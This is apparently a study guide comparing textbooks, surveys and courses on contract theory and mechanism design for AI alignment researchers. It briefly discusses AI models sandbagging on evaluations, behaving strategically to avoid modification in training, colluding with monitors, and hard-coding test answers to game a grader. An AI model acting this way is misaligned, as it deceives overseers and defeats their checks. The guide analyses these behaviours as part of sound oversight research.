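# Textbooks and learning paths in contract theory and mechanism design for alignment researchers

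## What contract theory and mechanism design study, and what alignment researchers want from them

Contract theory and mechanism design are related branches of microeconomics that study delegation under unequal information, where one party sets terms for another whose knowledge or actions it cannot fully observe. Economists developed most of the theory from the 1970s onward, thinking of relationships such as those between landlords and tenants, insurers and drivers, or regulators and utilities. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, have drawn on it since at least 2018, because a developer who trains a model and then gives it work is also delegating.

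### Principals, agents and what the principal cannot see

The party who sets the terms is the principal, and the party who acts or reports under them is the agent. In *The Theory of Incentives I*, the draft of a standard graduate text, Laffont and Martimort (2001) say that delegation becomes an incentive problem when the parties have different objectives and the agent has information that the principal lacks. If their objectives matched, the agent would use its private knowledge as the principal wished, and if the principal had that knowledge too, it could write a contract that dictates every move. The missing information comes in three kinds.

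Hidden action, or moral hazard, means that the agent's choice affects the outcome but the principal cannot observe the choice. Laffont and Martimort take an early example from Adam Smith. French landowners complained that their sharecroppers kept using the owner's cattle for carting instead of ploughing. The sharecroppers kept all the money from carting but split the harvest with the owner, so they got only half the gain from ploughing. The owner could see the harvest, but a poor one could also be due to bad weather. If effort alone determined the harvest, the owner could infer the effort from it and pay accordingly.

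Hidden information, or adverse selection, means that the agent knows something relevant that the principal does not. Economists call this private knowledge the agent's type. A motor insurer does not know how good a driver each applicant is. If it charges everyone the same premium, good drivers find the policy dear and bad drivers find it cheap, and the insurer may end up with mostly bad ones. (The same insurer faces hidden action as well, since it cannot watch how carefully a customer drives once the policy has started.)

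A fact is nonverifiable when both parties know it but neither can prove it to whoever enforces the contract. For example, a couple and their wedding caterer may both know that the food was bland, but a judge can't taste it a month later, so a clause promising a refund for bland food is hard to enforce.

### The constraints, in one small case

A firm hires a freelancer to repair a program. The repair succeeds with probability 0.8 if the freelancer works carefully and 0.4 otherwise. Working carefully costs the freelancer the equivalent of 10, and both sides are risk-neutral. The firm sees only whether the repair works. A contract sets what the agent, here the freelancer, receives for each outcome that both sides can observe and enforce payment on, so this contract consists of a payment for success and a payment for failure.

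If the firm could observe care, it would pay 10 for careful work and nothing otherwise. Care adds 0.4 to the chance of success, so it is worth paying for whenever a working program is worth at least 25 to the firm. This is the first best, the best outcome with full information.

Once care is hidden, the contract has to satisfy some constraints. Let the firm pay a bonus b for success and nothing for failure.

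- **Incentive compatibility** requires that the intended action be the agent's own best choice. Here 0.8b − 10 must be at least 0.4b, so b must be at least 25.
- **The participation constraint** requires that the agent do at least as well by accepting as by refusing. Here 0.8b − 10 must be at least 0, so b must be at least 12.5.
- **Limited liability** puts a lower bound on payments, usually zero. The firm cannot fine the freelancer for a failure.

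The firm therefore offers 25. It pays 20 on average for care that costs the freelancer 10, and the freelancer keeps the difference. At that price, the firm buys care only if a working program is worth 50 or more. For a program worth 40, care would add 16 on average and cost the freelancer only 10, but the firm goes without it because it would have to pay 20. The best outcome achievable when information is hidden is called the second best. Here it falls short of the first best for every program worth between 25 and 50.

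Fines would remove the loss. If the firm could pay 15 for success and charge 10 for failure, the freelancer would be just willing to take care, and the average payment would drop to 10. Laffont and Martimort prove this in general: when the agent is indifferent to risk and the principal can fine it freely, hidden action costs the principal nothing. Inefficiency arises when limited liability limits the fines, or when the agent dislikes risk and wants compensation for bearing it.

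All of this assumes that the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, a court enforces the resulting contract, and both sides know the probabilities and maximise their own expected utility.

### Contracts and mechanisms

A mechanism is a set of allowed messages and a rule that turns the messages sent into decisions and payments. One example is the sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays if she does, so she cannot gain by misstating what the object is worth to her. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) distinguish mechanism design, which gives agents reasons to report truthfully, from contract design, which gives them reasons to exert effort. "Incentive compatible" therefore refers to an honest report in mechanism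 design and to the intended action in contract theory.

AI agents answer questions and undergo evaluations, and then they act, so *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) requires a mechanism to secure honesty and obedience together. The difficult case is what the paper calls a double deviation, in which the agent misreports its type and then disobeys the recommendation that its false report produced. A rule that makes each deviation unprofitable on its own can still leave the combination profitable.

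Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, give the simplest example of what alignment researchers hope to get from these fields. Two AI systems each try to get as much of a cake as possible, while the human wants it split equally. The human has one system cut the cake and the other choose first. The cutter then divides it equally, although neither system values equality. This appeals to alignment researchers because the human doesn't have to fix the systems' goals first. But the human does have to know what those goals are, and the rule guarantees nothing if the systems pursue something other than cake. Bergemann and colleagues start from this difficulty and treat the agent's preferences as unknown to the designer.

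### A dictionary for machine learning

The translation between the two fields is now fairly standard, though authors differ on details. Zhang and colleagues suggest treating an agent's type as the parameters of a neural network or as the objective it maximises. Bergemann and colleagues include in the type both the model's preferences (its alignment) and its feasible actions and information (its capability). *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) adds screening and monitoring as remedies. A company screens models when it runs benchmarks before choosing one, much as an employer screens applicants, and monitors the chosen model when it checks outputs afterwards.

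| Economics | Machine learning | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Developer, user or overseer | Often several at once, with different aims |
| Agent | The trained model | In work on pricing, the company selling the model |
| Wage | Reward signal | Need not cost money, and in training it alters the recipient |
| Contract | Reward function or reward model | Access permissions do part of the same job |
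| Outcome | Evaluation result, such as a passed test or a rater's score | The score may miss what the principal cares about |
| Action | Policy, the model's rule for choosing what to do | Training adjusts a whole rule, not a single act |
| Type | The model's preferences, abilities and information | The developer made the model and still may not know them |
| Screening | Tests before deployment | The model may underperform on purpose |
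| Court | The grader or code that computes the reward | The principal usually owns it |

The last row shows what nonverifiability means in practice. The machine learning counterpart of the bland wedding dinner is an answer that a user and a model could both recognise as bad, but that the grading code scores as good.

The table simplifies some entries and has none for the participation constraint. A freelancer can turn down the job, but a trained model may not be able to, and the AI agent in Bergemann and colleagues' game has no chance to decline. The effect of removing the participation constraint depends on whether it was binding. In the freelancer example, the bonus of 25 already exceeded the 12.5 needed for participation, so removing the constraint changes nothing. In the version with fines, only the participation constraint limited the fines. Alignment researchers can use results of the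 first kind unchanged but have to rework the second kind. Dütting and colleagues model refusal as a zero-cost action, which makes the effect of removing it easy to see.

The wage is a worse fit because an employer who pays a bonus leaves the worker's tastes alone, whereas training adjusts the model's parameters in response to reward, and its preferences change with them. Laffont and Martimort quote a distinction from Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who wrote on management in 1938. He called offering objective inducements "the method of incentives" and changing people's attitudes "the method of persuasion". Contract theory is almost entirely about inducements, and training looks more like persuasion. Training also creates an incentive that no wage contract has, because a model that can tell it is in training may behave so as to avoid modification. The wage comparison fits better once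 the parameters are fixed. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) covers such a case, treating the language model as the agent and the reward model as the principal's tool for steering it while it answers. Even there, an entropy term keeps the model's choices spread out, so it does not simply pick the highest-reward answer.

LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that people bring their own values to a contract, while an AI system's values are programmed, so conflict with the system arises only because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. Bergemann and colleagues instead describe AI systems as having preferences that emerge from training and remain opaque to the people who ran it. Their description fits current language models better, because developers write down a training procedure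 and find out afterwards what it produced. If values were simply programmed, hidden information about preferences would hardly matter, and a reader could skip several textbook chapters.

Another difference is that rewards for an AI agent can be free and unbounded, as Bergemann and colleagues point out. The firm in the example gave up on care for the program worth 40 because it had to pay the bonus itself, but a reward signal of 25 or 2,500 costs a developer nothing extra. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) also separates capability, meaning what the agent can do, from authorisation, meaning what the mechanism permits it to do. A developer can withhold network access or a payment credential without having to offer the model anything in exchange, a tool that employers mostly lack.

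Costs matter again when the agent is a company. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), the agent is a model provider, the hidden action is which model the provider actually ran, and the customer can remove the moral hazard entirely when inspection is affordable and reveals the model used. This is ordinary contract theory applied to the price of AI services, and the textbook constraints hold more or less unchanged. It has little bearing on whether the model itself behaves as intended. Papers on both topics use the words "principal", "agent" and "AI" in their abstracts, so checking who receives the payment helps to tell them apart.

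Researchers dispute whether trained models optimise as the theory assumes. Bergemann and colleagues allow that "AI preferences" may be only shorthand for coherent behaviour. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes measuring how much an agent's policy responds to incentives rather than assuming that it does.

### What the Alignment Project asks of economists

*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is the fullest public list of what alignment researchers want from economic theory. UK AISI is a government body that runs a research fund called the Alignment Project. The fund opened in July 2025 and drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It awarded over £27 million in its first round and is now closed to applications. The economics agenda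 has four headings.

Information design is the study of which information to reveal in order to influence another party's decision. UK AISI asks what an AI system with objectives of its own would choose to reveal, and whether a designer can get it to reveal more, for instance by limiting the form its messages may take. Besides Bergemann and Morris's 2019 survey, the agenda names four classic papers, each with a different assumption about the sender or the receiver:

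- Crawford and Sobel (1982) on cheap talk, where claims cost nothing and nobody can check them
- Milgrom (1981) on disclosure, where the sender can withhold evidence but cannot forge it
- Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) on persuasion, where the sender commits in advance to what evidence it will produce
- Holmström (1984) on delegation, where the principal restricts the permitted choices and lets the informed agent pick among them

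Much of alignment researchers' interest in these fields comes from debate, a proposed training method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. UK AISI wants to know under what assumptions about strategic disclosure debate protocols fail.

Robust mechanism design is relevant because AI agents may take actions nobody anticipated. A safety argument that relies on listing everything a model can do stops working when the next model can do more. The agenda cites Bergemann and Morris (2005) on relaxing what the designer must know, and Carroll (2015), whose result in favour of paying a fixed share of the reward assumes that the agent has no severely harmful action such as sabotage. Another question on the agenda is which of an AI agent's actions a contract can cover at all, and the suggested starting point is Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's account of alignment as incomplete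 contracting. A further question concerns myopia, since an agent trained to care very little about the future has less reason to seek power but may also be less useful.

UK AISI provides less under its heading on bounded rationality. It writes that forecasts of how powerful systems will behave currently combine extrapolation from existing models with optimal strategies for agents that have unlimited or limited computing power. It asks whether behavioural economics or another field has an alternative that would lead to different predictions. The references here come from complexity theory and work on debate, and none is an economics paper, which suggests that nobody has yet found economics that would help. The textbooks offer little either. Laffont and Martimort's draft covers the limits of rational behaviour in about four pages near the end.

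The fourth heading covers commitment and collusion. An AI system may be able to show others its code or written reasoning, and so make promises and threats that people could not make credible. That could help agents cooperate, but it could also help a model collude with the system meant to monitor it, and several safety proposals depend on AI systems checking one another. The agenda cites Tennenholtz (2004), an early paper in open-source game theory, which studies players who can read one another's programs. It also cites a list of open problems by Critch and colleagues (2022). The agenda leaves open what "independent" should mean when a protocol calls for independent models.

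UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* warns that the detail it gives a subfield mostly reflects where the Institute and its collaborators have worked so far, so the agenda is not a ranking. It has started to produce results. A grant from the Alignment Project supported the paper by Bergemann, Koh and Morris, who call their examples deliberately stylised and hope they will lead to more serious empirical work. So far the case for economics in alignment rests on models and proofs, and nobody has shown that a mechanism from this literature makes a frontier system safer.

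### Choosing what to read

The agenda and the papers of 2026 suggest judging a textbook chapter by whether current alignment work uses its ideas. An idea should count as used if a paper or an open problem depends on the chapter's model, theorem or method of proof, but not if a paper only cites it in an introduction.

The revelation principle, which lets a designer consider only mechanisms that ask agents for their types and make truthful reporting optimal, is clearly relevant to alignment, since Bergemann and colleagues and Tian each prove a version for AI agents. Hidden action is also relevant. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* builds on it and on the older result that paying for one measured task distorts effort on others. Laffont and Martimort's applications to efficiency wages, wholesale contracts and insurance are useful to economists but not relevant enough to alignment to include. The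 model of a monopolist buying from a supplier of unknown cost is still a useful prerequisite. No alignment paper depends on that model, but most students learn from it how one type's incentive to imitate another shapes a contract, and the AI papers assume that skill.

Chapters that pass are worth learning to working fluency, which means being able to set up a small model, solve it, read a proof in a current paper and identify the assumption the result depends on. This is more than a survey article gives and less than an economics doctorate requires. In the freelancer example, it means seeing that limited liability causes the loss, because fines make the loss disappear. A harder exercise comes from Bergemann and colleagues, who study sandbagging, where a capable model pretends to be less capable. They show that when more capable models are also less biased, evaluations can let a designer do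 as well as if the model's capability and bias were known. If more capable models are more biased, asking the model anything is futile, and the best the designer can do is fix one set of permitted actions for every type.

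## The four standard graduate textbooks compared

Four standard graduate textbooks on contract theory and mechanism design suit an alignment researcher who wants working fluency. *The Theory of Incentives* (Laffont and Martimort, 2002) covers the relationship between one principal and one agent. *Contract Theory* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 2005) adds several agents, long relationships and incomplete contracts, which don't set terms for every circumstance or action. *The Economics of Contracts* (Salanié, 2005) covers much of the same material in about a third of the pages. *An Introduction to the Theory of Mechanism Design* (Börgers, 2015) leaves out effort and covers rules for getting people to reveal what they know.

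Laffont and Martimort is the safest choice for someone buying a single book. Readers whose project involves several AI systems or incomplete contracts have reason to prefer Bolton and Dewatripont. Salanié suits a reader with little time, and Börgers suits one who works only on eliciting honest reports.

### What the books cover

Laffont and Martimort open with a chapter of history, then give two chapters to hidden information, two to hidden action and one to nonverifiability. The last three chapters combine these problems, repeat them over time and discuss the limits of the theory. They introduce each problem in its simplest version, in which the agent has two possible types or chooses between two levels of effort, as the freelancer did. Chapter 3 then begins with more than two types, and chapter 5 with more than two levels of effort. The authors relax their assumptions gradually, so a reader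 can see which one a result depends on.

Laffont and Martimort meant the restriction to one agent to be temporary. In the introduction to their 2001 draft, they call the book Volume I and the first of three steps. Laffont died in 2004, and Martimort's 2024 CV at the Toulouse School of Economics lists no sequel, though it does list a two-volume edited collection from 2017 called *The Economic Theory of Incentives*. The restriction matters for alignment because debate, AI monitors and collusion all involve at least two agents. However, the book has a 25-page section (7.1) on agents who hold private information and then take a hidden action. This is the setting of the double deviation, and the section is the closest in any of the textbooks to the paper by Bergemann, Koh and Morris.

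Bolton and Dewatripont divide their thirteen chapters into an introduction and four parts. Part I covers a principal and a single agent. It includes signalling, where the informed party moves first and reveals its type by doing something costly, and, in chapter 5, the disclosure of private information that its holder can prove. Laffont and Martimort have no chapter on either subject, and the second is close to what UK AISI asks about AI systems that withhold evidence. Part II covers auctions and trade, then hidden action by several agents who may collude. Part III covers the basic problems repeated over time. Part IV spends three chapters on incomplete contracts, whereas Laffont and Martimort have a 25-page chapter on nonverifiability and five pages on hold-up, where one party invests in a relationship and may then lose the gains when the other renegotiates.

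Salanié has two chapters on hidden information, then one each on signalling, hidden action, repeated contracts, incomplete contracts and empirical work. It is important to get the second edition, in which he added the limited liability model behind the freelancer example to the chapter on hidden action. He also added common agency, in which one agent serves several principals, as a deployed model serves its developer and its users. He expanded the material on collusion and rewrote the chapter on incomplete contracts. At least one bookseller labels the first edition, Salanié (1997), as the second, so buyers should go by the year.

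Börgers's eleven chapters start with screening, where a seller faces one buyer with a private valuation, then cover mechanisms for many agents, and end with robust and dynamic mechanism design. He proves some of the best-known theorems in the field. Myerson's identifies the auction that earns the seller the most. Myerson and Satterthwaite's shows that no mechanism can guarantee efficient trade between a buyer and a seller who each have private valuations, unless an outsider subsidises it. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's shows that only trivial voting systems, such as dictatorship, never reward a dishonest vote. The book covers honest reporting in depth, but it has no chapter on hidden action and doesn't explain how to pay for effort. It is the only one of the four with a chapter on robust mechanism design, a topic on UK AISI's agenda. Chapter 8 is also useful because it covers settings without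 payments, such as a developer restricting what a model may do.

| | Laffont and Martimort | Bolton and Dewatripont | Salanié | Börgers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edition | First, 2002 | First, 2005 | Second, 2005 | First, 2015 |
| Pages | 440 | 724 | 256 | 264 |
| Hidden action | Two chapters, plus parts of three more | Three chapters, plus part of a fourth | One chapter, plus later extensions | None |
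| Several agents | No | Yes | Briefly | Yes, with hidden information only |
| Incomplete contracts | One chapter on nonverifiability, five pages on hold-up | Three chapters | One chapter | None |
| Order of topics | Hidden information, hidden action, nonverifiability, mixtures, repetition | One agent, several agents, repetition, incomplete contracts | Hidden information, signalling, hidden action, repetition, incomplete contracts | One agent, examples with many, general theory, robust and dynamic mechanisms |
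| Mathematics | Constrained optimisation; optimal control in places | Calculus, probability, constrained optimisation | Similar, with an appendix on game theory | Real analysis |
| Style of proof | Small models solved in full | Simple models and many applications | Compact, with the emphasis on method | Lemmas and propositions |
| Exercises | In a separate booklet | 54, in a final chapter | After chapters 2 to 5 | At the ends of chapters |
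| Solutions | In the same booklet | 27, in a separate manual | None listed | None listed |
| Corrections | None listed | None listed | None listed | Author's list, 2019 |
| Legal free version | 2001 draft | None | None | None |

### Mathematics and proofs

Most of the mathematics in Laffont and Martimort is constrained optimisation, which machine learning researchers already know. Sappington (2019) asks students in a doctoral course at the University of Florida to know microeconomics well and be comfortable with constrained optimisation. The course syllabus, *Information and Incentives*, refers to Laffont and Martimort section by section.

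The less familiar skill is working out which constraints matter. With two types of agent there are four constraints, since each type must be willing to accept its own contract and must prefer it to the one meant for the other type. Laffont and Martimort usually start by guessing which two hold with equality. These are typically the participation constraint of the less efficient type and the incentive constraint of the more efficient type, which would otherwise pretend to be less efficient. They substitute both into the principal's objective, maximise it, then check that the solution satisfies the other two constraints.

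Sometimes the principal wants something that no incentive-compatible contract can deliver. Laffont and Martimort (2003) give an example in *Introduction to Incentive Theory*, a booklet of exercises to go with the textbook. A firm is run by its workers, who maximise income per head. The government wants a more productive firm to employ more people, but the workers want it to employ fewer, because it has less need of extra members to spread its fixed costs. Any contract that gets the firm to reveal its productivity truthfully must make the more productive firm no larger than the less productive one. The government does best by setting one size for both, which makes no use of what the firm knows. Bergemann and colleagues' result on sandbagging has the same form when more capable models are also more biased.

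With a continuum of types, the principal chooses a function instead of two contracts, and the solutions in the booklet switch to optimal control, using a Hamiltonian and Pontryagin's principle. Readers who know control theory or continuous-time reinforcement learning will recognise the technique. The textbook covers it in appendices 3.1 to 3.3, which Sappington assigns for this case.

Börgers uses a different order. He first describes every incentive-compatible mechanism, and only then considers the designer's goal to choose the best one. In his basic model, an agent of type θ who receives quantity q and pays t has utility θq − t. For any given report, this utility is a straight line in θ, so the agent's utility from its best report is the maximum of many straight lines and therefore convex in θ. The slope of this maximum is the quantity the agent receives. Integrating the slope recovers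 the utility, so the quantities assigned to the types determine every type's utility and payment up to a constant.

The integration step requires absolute continuity, and the book's first proof of it has a gap. Börgers (2019), in *Corrections for "An Introduction to the Theory of Mechanism Design"*, explains that the original argument did not cover the endpoints of the interval, and repairs it with a theorem from a real analysis text. The proof gives a fair idea of the book's mathematical level. A reader on Douban, a Chinese review site, recalls that an early draft listed Royden's graduate text *Real Analysis* as the mathematical prerequisite, and that the published book requires only Rudin, which many students read as undergraduates. This is one reader's memory, but it suggests that a machine learning researcher who has taken a proof-based analysis course can follow the book if they look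 some things up.

Bolton and Dewatripont emphasise applications over general theorems and treat simple models intuitively. Most of their applications come from labour economics, industrial organisation and corporate finance, so a reader from machine learning has to work through a good deal of economic detail to find the underlying model. Salanié emphasises method and covers applications only briefly. He aims to teach readers to build their own models, which is part of working fluency, but his book is 256 pages long and has little room for intermediate steps.

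### Exercises, solutions and corrections

Anyone studying alone needs exercises with answers. Campbell, Cohen and colleagues' *Solutions Manual to Accompany Contract Theory* (2007, 140 pages) solves 27 of Bolton and Dewatripont's 54 exercises, grouped by chapter. Several of the exercises introduce ideas and applications that the main text leaves out. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Assignments* offers free homework sets from a course that used the book, and some of the sets refer to the book's problems.

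Salanié's textbook has exercises only for the chapters on hidden information, signalling and hidden action, so it gives readers no practice with repeated or incomplete contracts.

Laffont and Martimort's table of contents lists no exercises, which would be a serious drawback without their 2003 booklet. The booklet has twelve exercises on hidden information, ten on hidden action, and a group that mixes the two. Worked solutions take up much of its roughly 114 pages. The easiest copy to find online is a repost on a document-sharing site, so a reader who wants a legitimate copy may have to ask a library or a teacher.

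One of its exercises, on monitoring, shows the standard. An entrepreneur with no money needs a loan of 40. If she works, the project has an expected return of 50. If she shirks, it returns nothing, but she gets a private benefit worth 60. No loan contract alone can get her to work, since even the whole return is worth less to her than shirking. The lender, however, can pay 5 to check on her, and if he catches her shirking, he forces her to work and keeps the entire return. The two choose at the same time, and as long as the contract leaves her some share of the return, neither can settle on a fixed choice. If she always worked, he would stop checking, and then she would shirk. In equilibrium, each randomises so that the other is indifferent. The lender is indifferent when the chance that she shirks, times the 50 he recovers by catching her, equals the 5 that checking costs, so she shirks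 one time in ten. If her private benefit rose from 60 to 600, the lender would check more often, but she would still shirk one time in ten.

An alignment researcher can read the lender as an overseer deciding how often to inspect an AI model's work. In the lending model, misbehaviour becomes rarer only if inspection gets cheaper or the lender gains more from catching it. This result assumes that the lender cannot commit to a rate of inspection, and spotting that assumption is good practice for reading papers on AI oversight.

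Börgers' list of corrections, dated April 2019, is four pages long and worth keeping beside the book. Many entries fix misprints, but a few affect the mathematics. Proposition 4.8 is true as stated, but its proof has several gaps, which Börgers fills. Proposition 7.8 is not quite true. Its proof divides by a constant attached to each agent, and the result can fail if one of those constants is zero. The same problem affects proposition 7.6. The book also says that extending proposition 5.6 to infinitely many alternatives is only a matter of notation, but Börgers has since accepted that it is a real mathematical problem.

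### Free versions and section numbers

The February 2001 draft of Laffont and Martimort's book is available for free from the University of Toulouse's repository. It contains nearly everything in the printed book, but it counts each chapter's introduction as the first section, so every later section is one number higher than in print. The revelation principle is in section 2.10 of the draft (2.9 in print), the multitask problem is in 5.3 (5.2 in print), and hold-up is in 9.5 (9.4 in print).

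Chapter 8, on repeated relationships, does not follow this rule. Repeated hidden action is section 8.4 in the draft and 8.2 in print, because the draft has an extra section before it on principals who cannot commit. The draft chapter also ends with insurance contracts, while the printed one ends with implicit incentives. University syllabuses use the printed numbers. The exercise booklet mixes the two, using the printed number for a model of effort with limited liability (5.1.2) but the draft number for the section on more general preferences (2.11, which is 2.10 in print).

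The publisher of Laffont and Martimort offers the contents and foreword free online but charges for the chapters. Neither Bolton and Dewatripont nor Salanié has a legal free edition. According to the same Douban reader, the author's homepage used to have a draft of Börgers with many passages still unwritten. The nearest free substitute for Börgers is Mailath's *Modeling Strategic Behavior* (2019), a textbook on game theory and mechanism design based on a first-year graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania. Mailath posts the whole book as a PDF, last corrected in September 2025, with a list of corrections at the back. It suits readers who need to learn game theory anyway.

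### What university courses assign

Syllabuses show which chapters teachers consider essential. Martimort teaches a master's course in Toulouse with Patrick Rey. For hidden information, *Microeconomics 2* (Martimort and Rey, 2024) assigns chapters 2 and 3 of Laffont and Martimort and chapter 2 of Bolton and Dewatripont. For hidden action, it assigns chapters 4 and 5 of Laffont and Martimort and chapter 4 of Bolton and Dewatripont. The second half of the course covers public goods, trade, auctions and hierarchies, all of which involve several parties. Martimort names his own book as the textbook for that half too, but nearly all the readings he lists are journal articles, which confirms how little the book covers several agents.

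In his Florida syllabus, Sappington assigns sections 2.1 to 2.8, 3.1 and 3.5 for hidden information with discrete types, 2.9 for the revelation principle, chapter 4 and section 5.1 for hidden action, and 5.2 for multiple tasks. Together these come to about 105 pages, a quarter of the book. He also assigns section 3.6 on audits, which is relevant to research on monitoring AI systems. However, he draws his lectures mainly from articles and describes the textbook as useful but not required.

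MIT OpenCourseWare's *Readings*, from a 2005 doctoral course, covers every chapter of Bolton and Dewatripont after the introduction except chapter 5, on disclosure. That chapter is one of the more important ones for an alignment researcher, so economists' syllabuses need some adjusting. A shorter 2016 reading list from the University of Oslo includes only chapters 1 to 4 and chapter 11, the first chapter on incomplete contracts.

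Börgers is suited to a different kind of course. Feng (2022), in *Advanced Micro 2*, uses it as the main reference for a doctoral course in mechanism design at Bocconi University. Feng expects students to know game theory at an advanced undergraduate level but doesn't require any mechanism design. Machine learning researchers who have met Nash equilibrium only in passing should study more game theory first.

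Salanié is mostly a supporting text. *Theory of incentives* (Bourlès, 2023), a French master's course, lists it beside the two larger books on contracts, and MIT OpenCourseWare lists it as an additional reference.

The courses all cover the basic models of hidden information and hidden action but differ in what they add. Most of the additions that matter for alignment, such as collusion, disclosure and robustness, come from articles or from chapters that only some teachers assign.

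### The general alternative

Many economists first meet this material in *Microeconomic Theory* by Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green (1995), the standard text for first-year doctoral students. Chapter 13 covers adverse selection, signalling and screening, chapter 14 covers the principal-agent problem, and chapter 23 covers mechanism design. Martimort and Rey assign chapters 13 and 14 of the book alongside the specialised texts, and reading lists at Oslo and MIT also include it.

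The three chapters are a reasonable way to try the subject for a reader who isn't yet sure they want a whole textbook, particularly one with access to a university library. They cover hidden action and general mechanisms in one book with one notation, which none of the four specialised texts does. But they build on the book's earlier chapters on choice under uncertainty and game theory, so a newcomer will have to go back and read parts of both. The book has no chapter on incomplete contracts, and it predates all the robustness work that UK AISI cites. Someone who already knows they want to work on incentives for AI agents would do better to start with Laffont and Martimort's book, which requires less background and goes further.

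### New editions and recent rivals

None of the four books has a newer edition than the one compared here. In June 2026 the German bookseller Schweitzer still listed only the first editions of Bolton and Dewatripont and of Börgers. MIT Press reissued the second edition of Salanié in paperback in 2017.

James Mirrlees, who shared the 1996 Nobel prize in economics, wrote in an endorsement that Laffont and Martimort would surely be the standard reference for some years, and possibly for many if the field slowed down. The field has kept developing, but teachers still use the book. The University of St. Gallen's *Economics of Contracts* (2025), for a five-day doctoral course in spring 2026, lists two textbooks as optional reading alongside the lecture notes: Laffont and Martimort, and Bolton and Dewatripont. The basic models have changed little since 2002. These books lack newer theory, including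 Kamenica and Gentzkow's 2011 work on persuasion, which came after all but Börgers.

No full-length rival to the four textbooks appeared in 2025 or 2026. Lanchimba's *Contract Theory* (2026) is a new introduction, but it is a 34-page chapter in a textbook on industrial organisation. Christian Kroer's *Games, Markets, and Online Learning* (2026) is book-length, free as a preprint, and accessible to computer scientists and others with a background in optimisation. It covers game theory and market design through no-regret learning, the study of algorithms that do nearly as well over time as the best fixed choice in hindsight. It can prepare a machine learning researcher for auctions and equilibrium, but it does not replace a text on contracts. The long introduction for computer scientists by Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen is the closest to a new textbook on contracts.

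## Surveys, lecture notes and introductions for computer scientists

The four textbooks total almost 1,700 pages. Several surveys and sets of notes cover parts of the same material in 16 to 200 pages each, and nearly all are free. Those written for computer scientists are the quickest way for a machine learning researcher to learn how to pay for hidden effort, because they use linear programming, approximation and regret bounds. They have very little on agents with several tasks, incomplete contracts or control rights, so anyone whose project depends on these topics still needs an economics text.

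### From sixteen pages to two hundred

The introduction by Dütting and colleagues goes from the basic model to current research in 16 pages. Readers need linear programming and big-O notation but no economics. The agent chooses from a finite list of actions, each with a cost and a probability of producing each outcome. For every action, the principal solves a linear program to find the cheapest payments that make the agent willing to choose it, then picks the action that leaves her the most. The freelancer example needs two programs, one for careful work, which gives the bonus of 25, and one for careless work, which gives no payment.

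The programs also show which actions no contract can induce. Hermalin and Katz proved in 1991 that an action is out of reach exactly when some random mix of the other actions produces the same outcome probabilities at a lower average cost. Suppose a coding model has three options:

- write an honest solution, which costs it 10 in effort and passes the tests with probability 0.8
- hard-code the expected answers, which costs 2 and always passes
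- do nothing, which costs 0 and always fails

An agent that hard-codes four times in five and otherwise does nothing has an average cost of 1.6 and passes as often as one that does honest work. So at least one of the two shortcuts beats honest work, whatever the payments for a pass or a fail. The theorem holds for payments of any size, even when reward costs the developer nothing, so the developer has to change what the grader can observe.

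The introduction then covers linear contracts, which pay the agent a fixed share of the principal's reward. In its running example, the best linear contract earns the principal 3 and the best contract of any kind earns her 3.5. After a section on teams, it ends with a principal who doesn't know the agent's costs or probabilities and has to learn from experience, posting a new contract each round.

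The measure there is regret, the total shortfall against the best fixed contract in hindsight. Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023 that with linear contracts, regret over S rounds grows roughly as S to the power 2/3. With unrestricted contracts and m possible outcomes, it can grow at least as fast as S to the power 1 − 1/(m+2). For a million rounds and ten outcomes, ignoring constants, that is about 10,000 for linear contracts and 316,000 for unrestricted ones. Linear contracts are easier to learn because a principal who slightly overshoots the best share loses only a little. With unrestricted contracts, a small change in most directions can make the agent choose a different action.

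The comparison favors linear contracts because the benchmark is only the best linear contract, which may itself be poor. The agent in this model also responds to each round's contract separately, so the analysis doesn't cover agents that behave well now to influence later contracts. Such behavior is one of the main worries about AI models in training.

*Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) covers the same subject in 202 pages, with proofs. It adds sections on agents with private types, on machine learning, and on contracts for social purposes such as preventing deforestation. This monograph is a better comparison for the textbooks than the short introduction is.

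In one of its machine learning examples, a client pays a contractor to train a classifier. The client can measure the classifier's error on a test set, but can't tell whether a high error means the contractor collected too little data or the task is inherently hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed in 2024 that a linear contract still gets the client about 63% of what she would get by training the classifier herself, provided that data is cheap enough and she knows an upper bound on the unavoidable error.

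The monograph also covers ambiguous contracts, in which the principal announces several payment rules and keeps secret which one applies. Such a contract can make honest work obtainable in the coding example. One rule might pay 12.5 for a pass and nothing for a fail, and the other 50 for a fail and nothing for a pass. Honest work earns 10 on average under both rules, which just covers its cost. Hard-coding earns nothing under the second rule, and doing nothing earns nothing under the first. A model that judges each option by its worst case therefore has no reason to take a shortcut. But Dütting and colleagues report that ambiguity no longer helps the principal once the agent can randomise. The mix of shortcuts would again earn 10 at a cost of 1.6.

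*Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) is a more specialised survey that covers agents who can combine actions and principals who must choose a team. In one example, success is worth 1 to the principal, and three actions raise its probability by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, at costs of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The agent adds the first action once its share of the reward reaches one third, the second at one half and the third at 0.8. The principal's expected profit at these shares is 0.20, 0.25 and 0.20, so she offers one half and forgoes the third action, although it would add more value than it costs.

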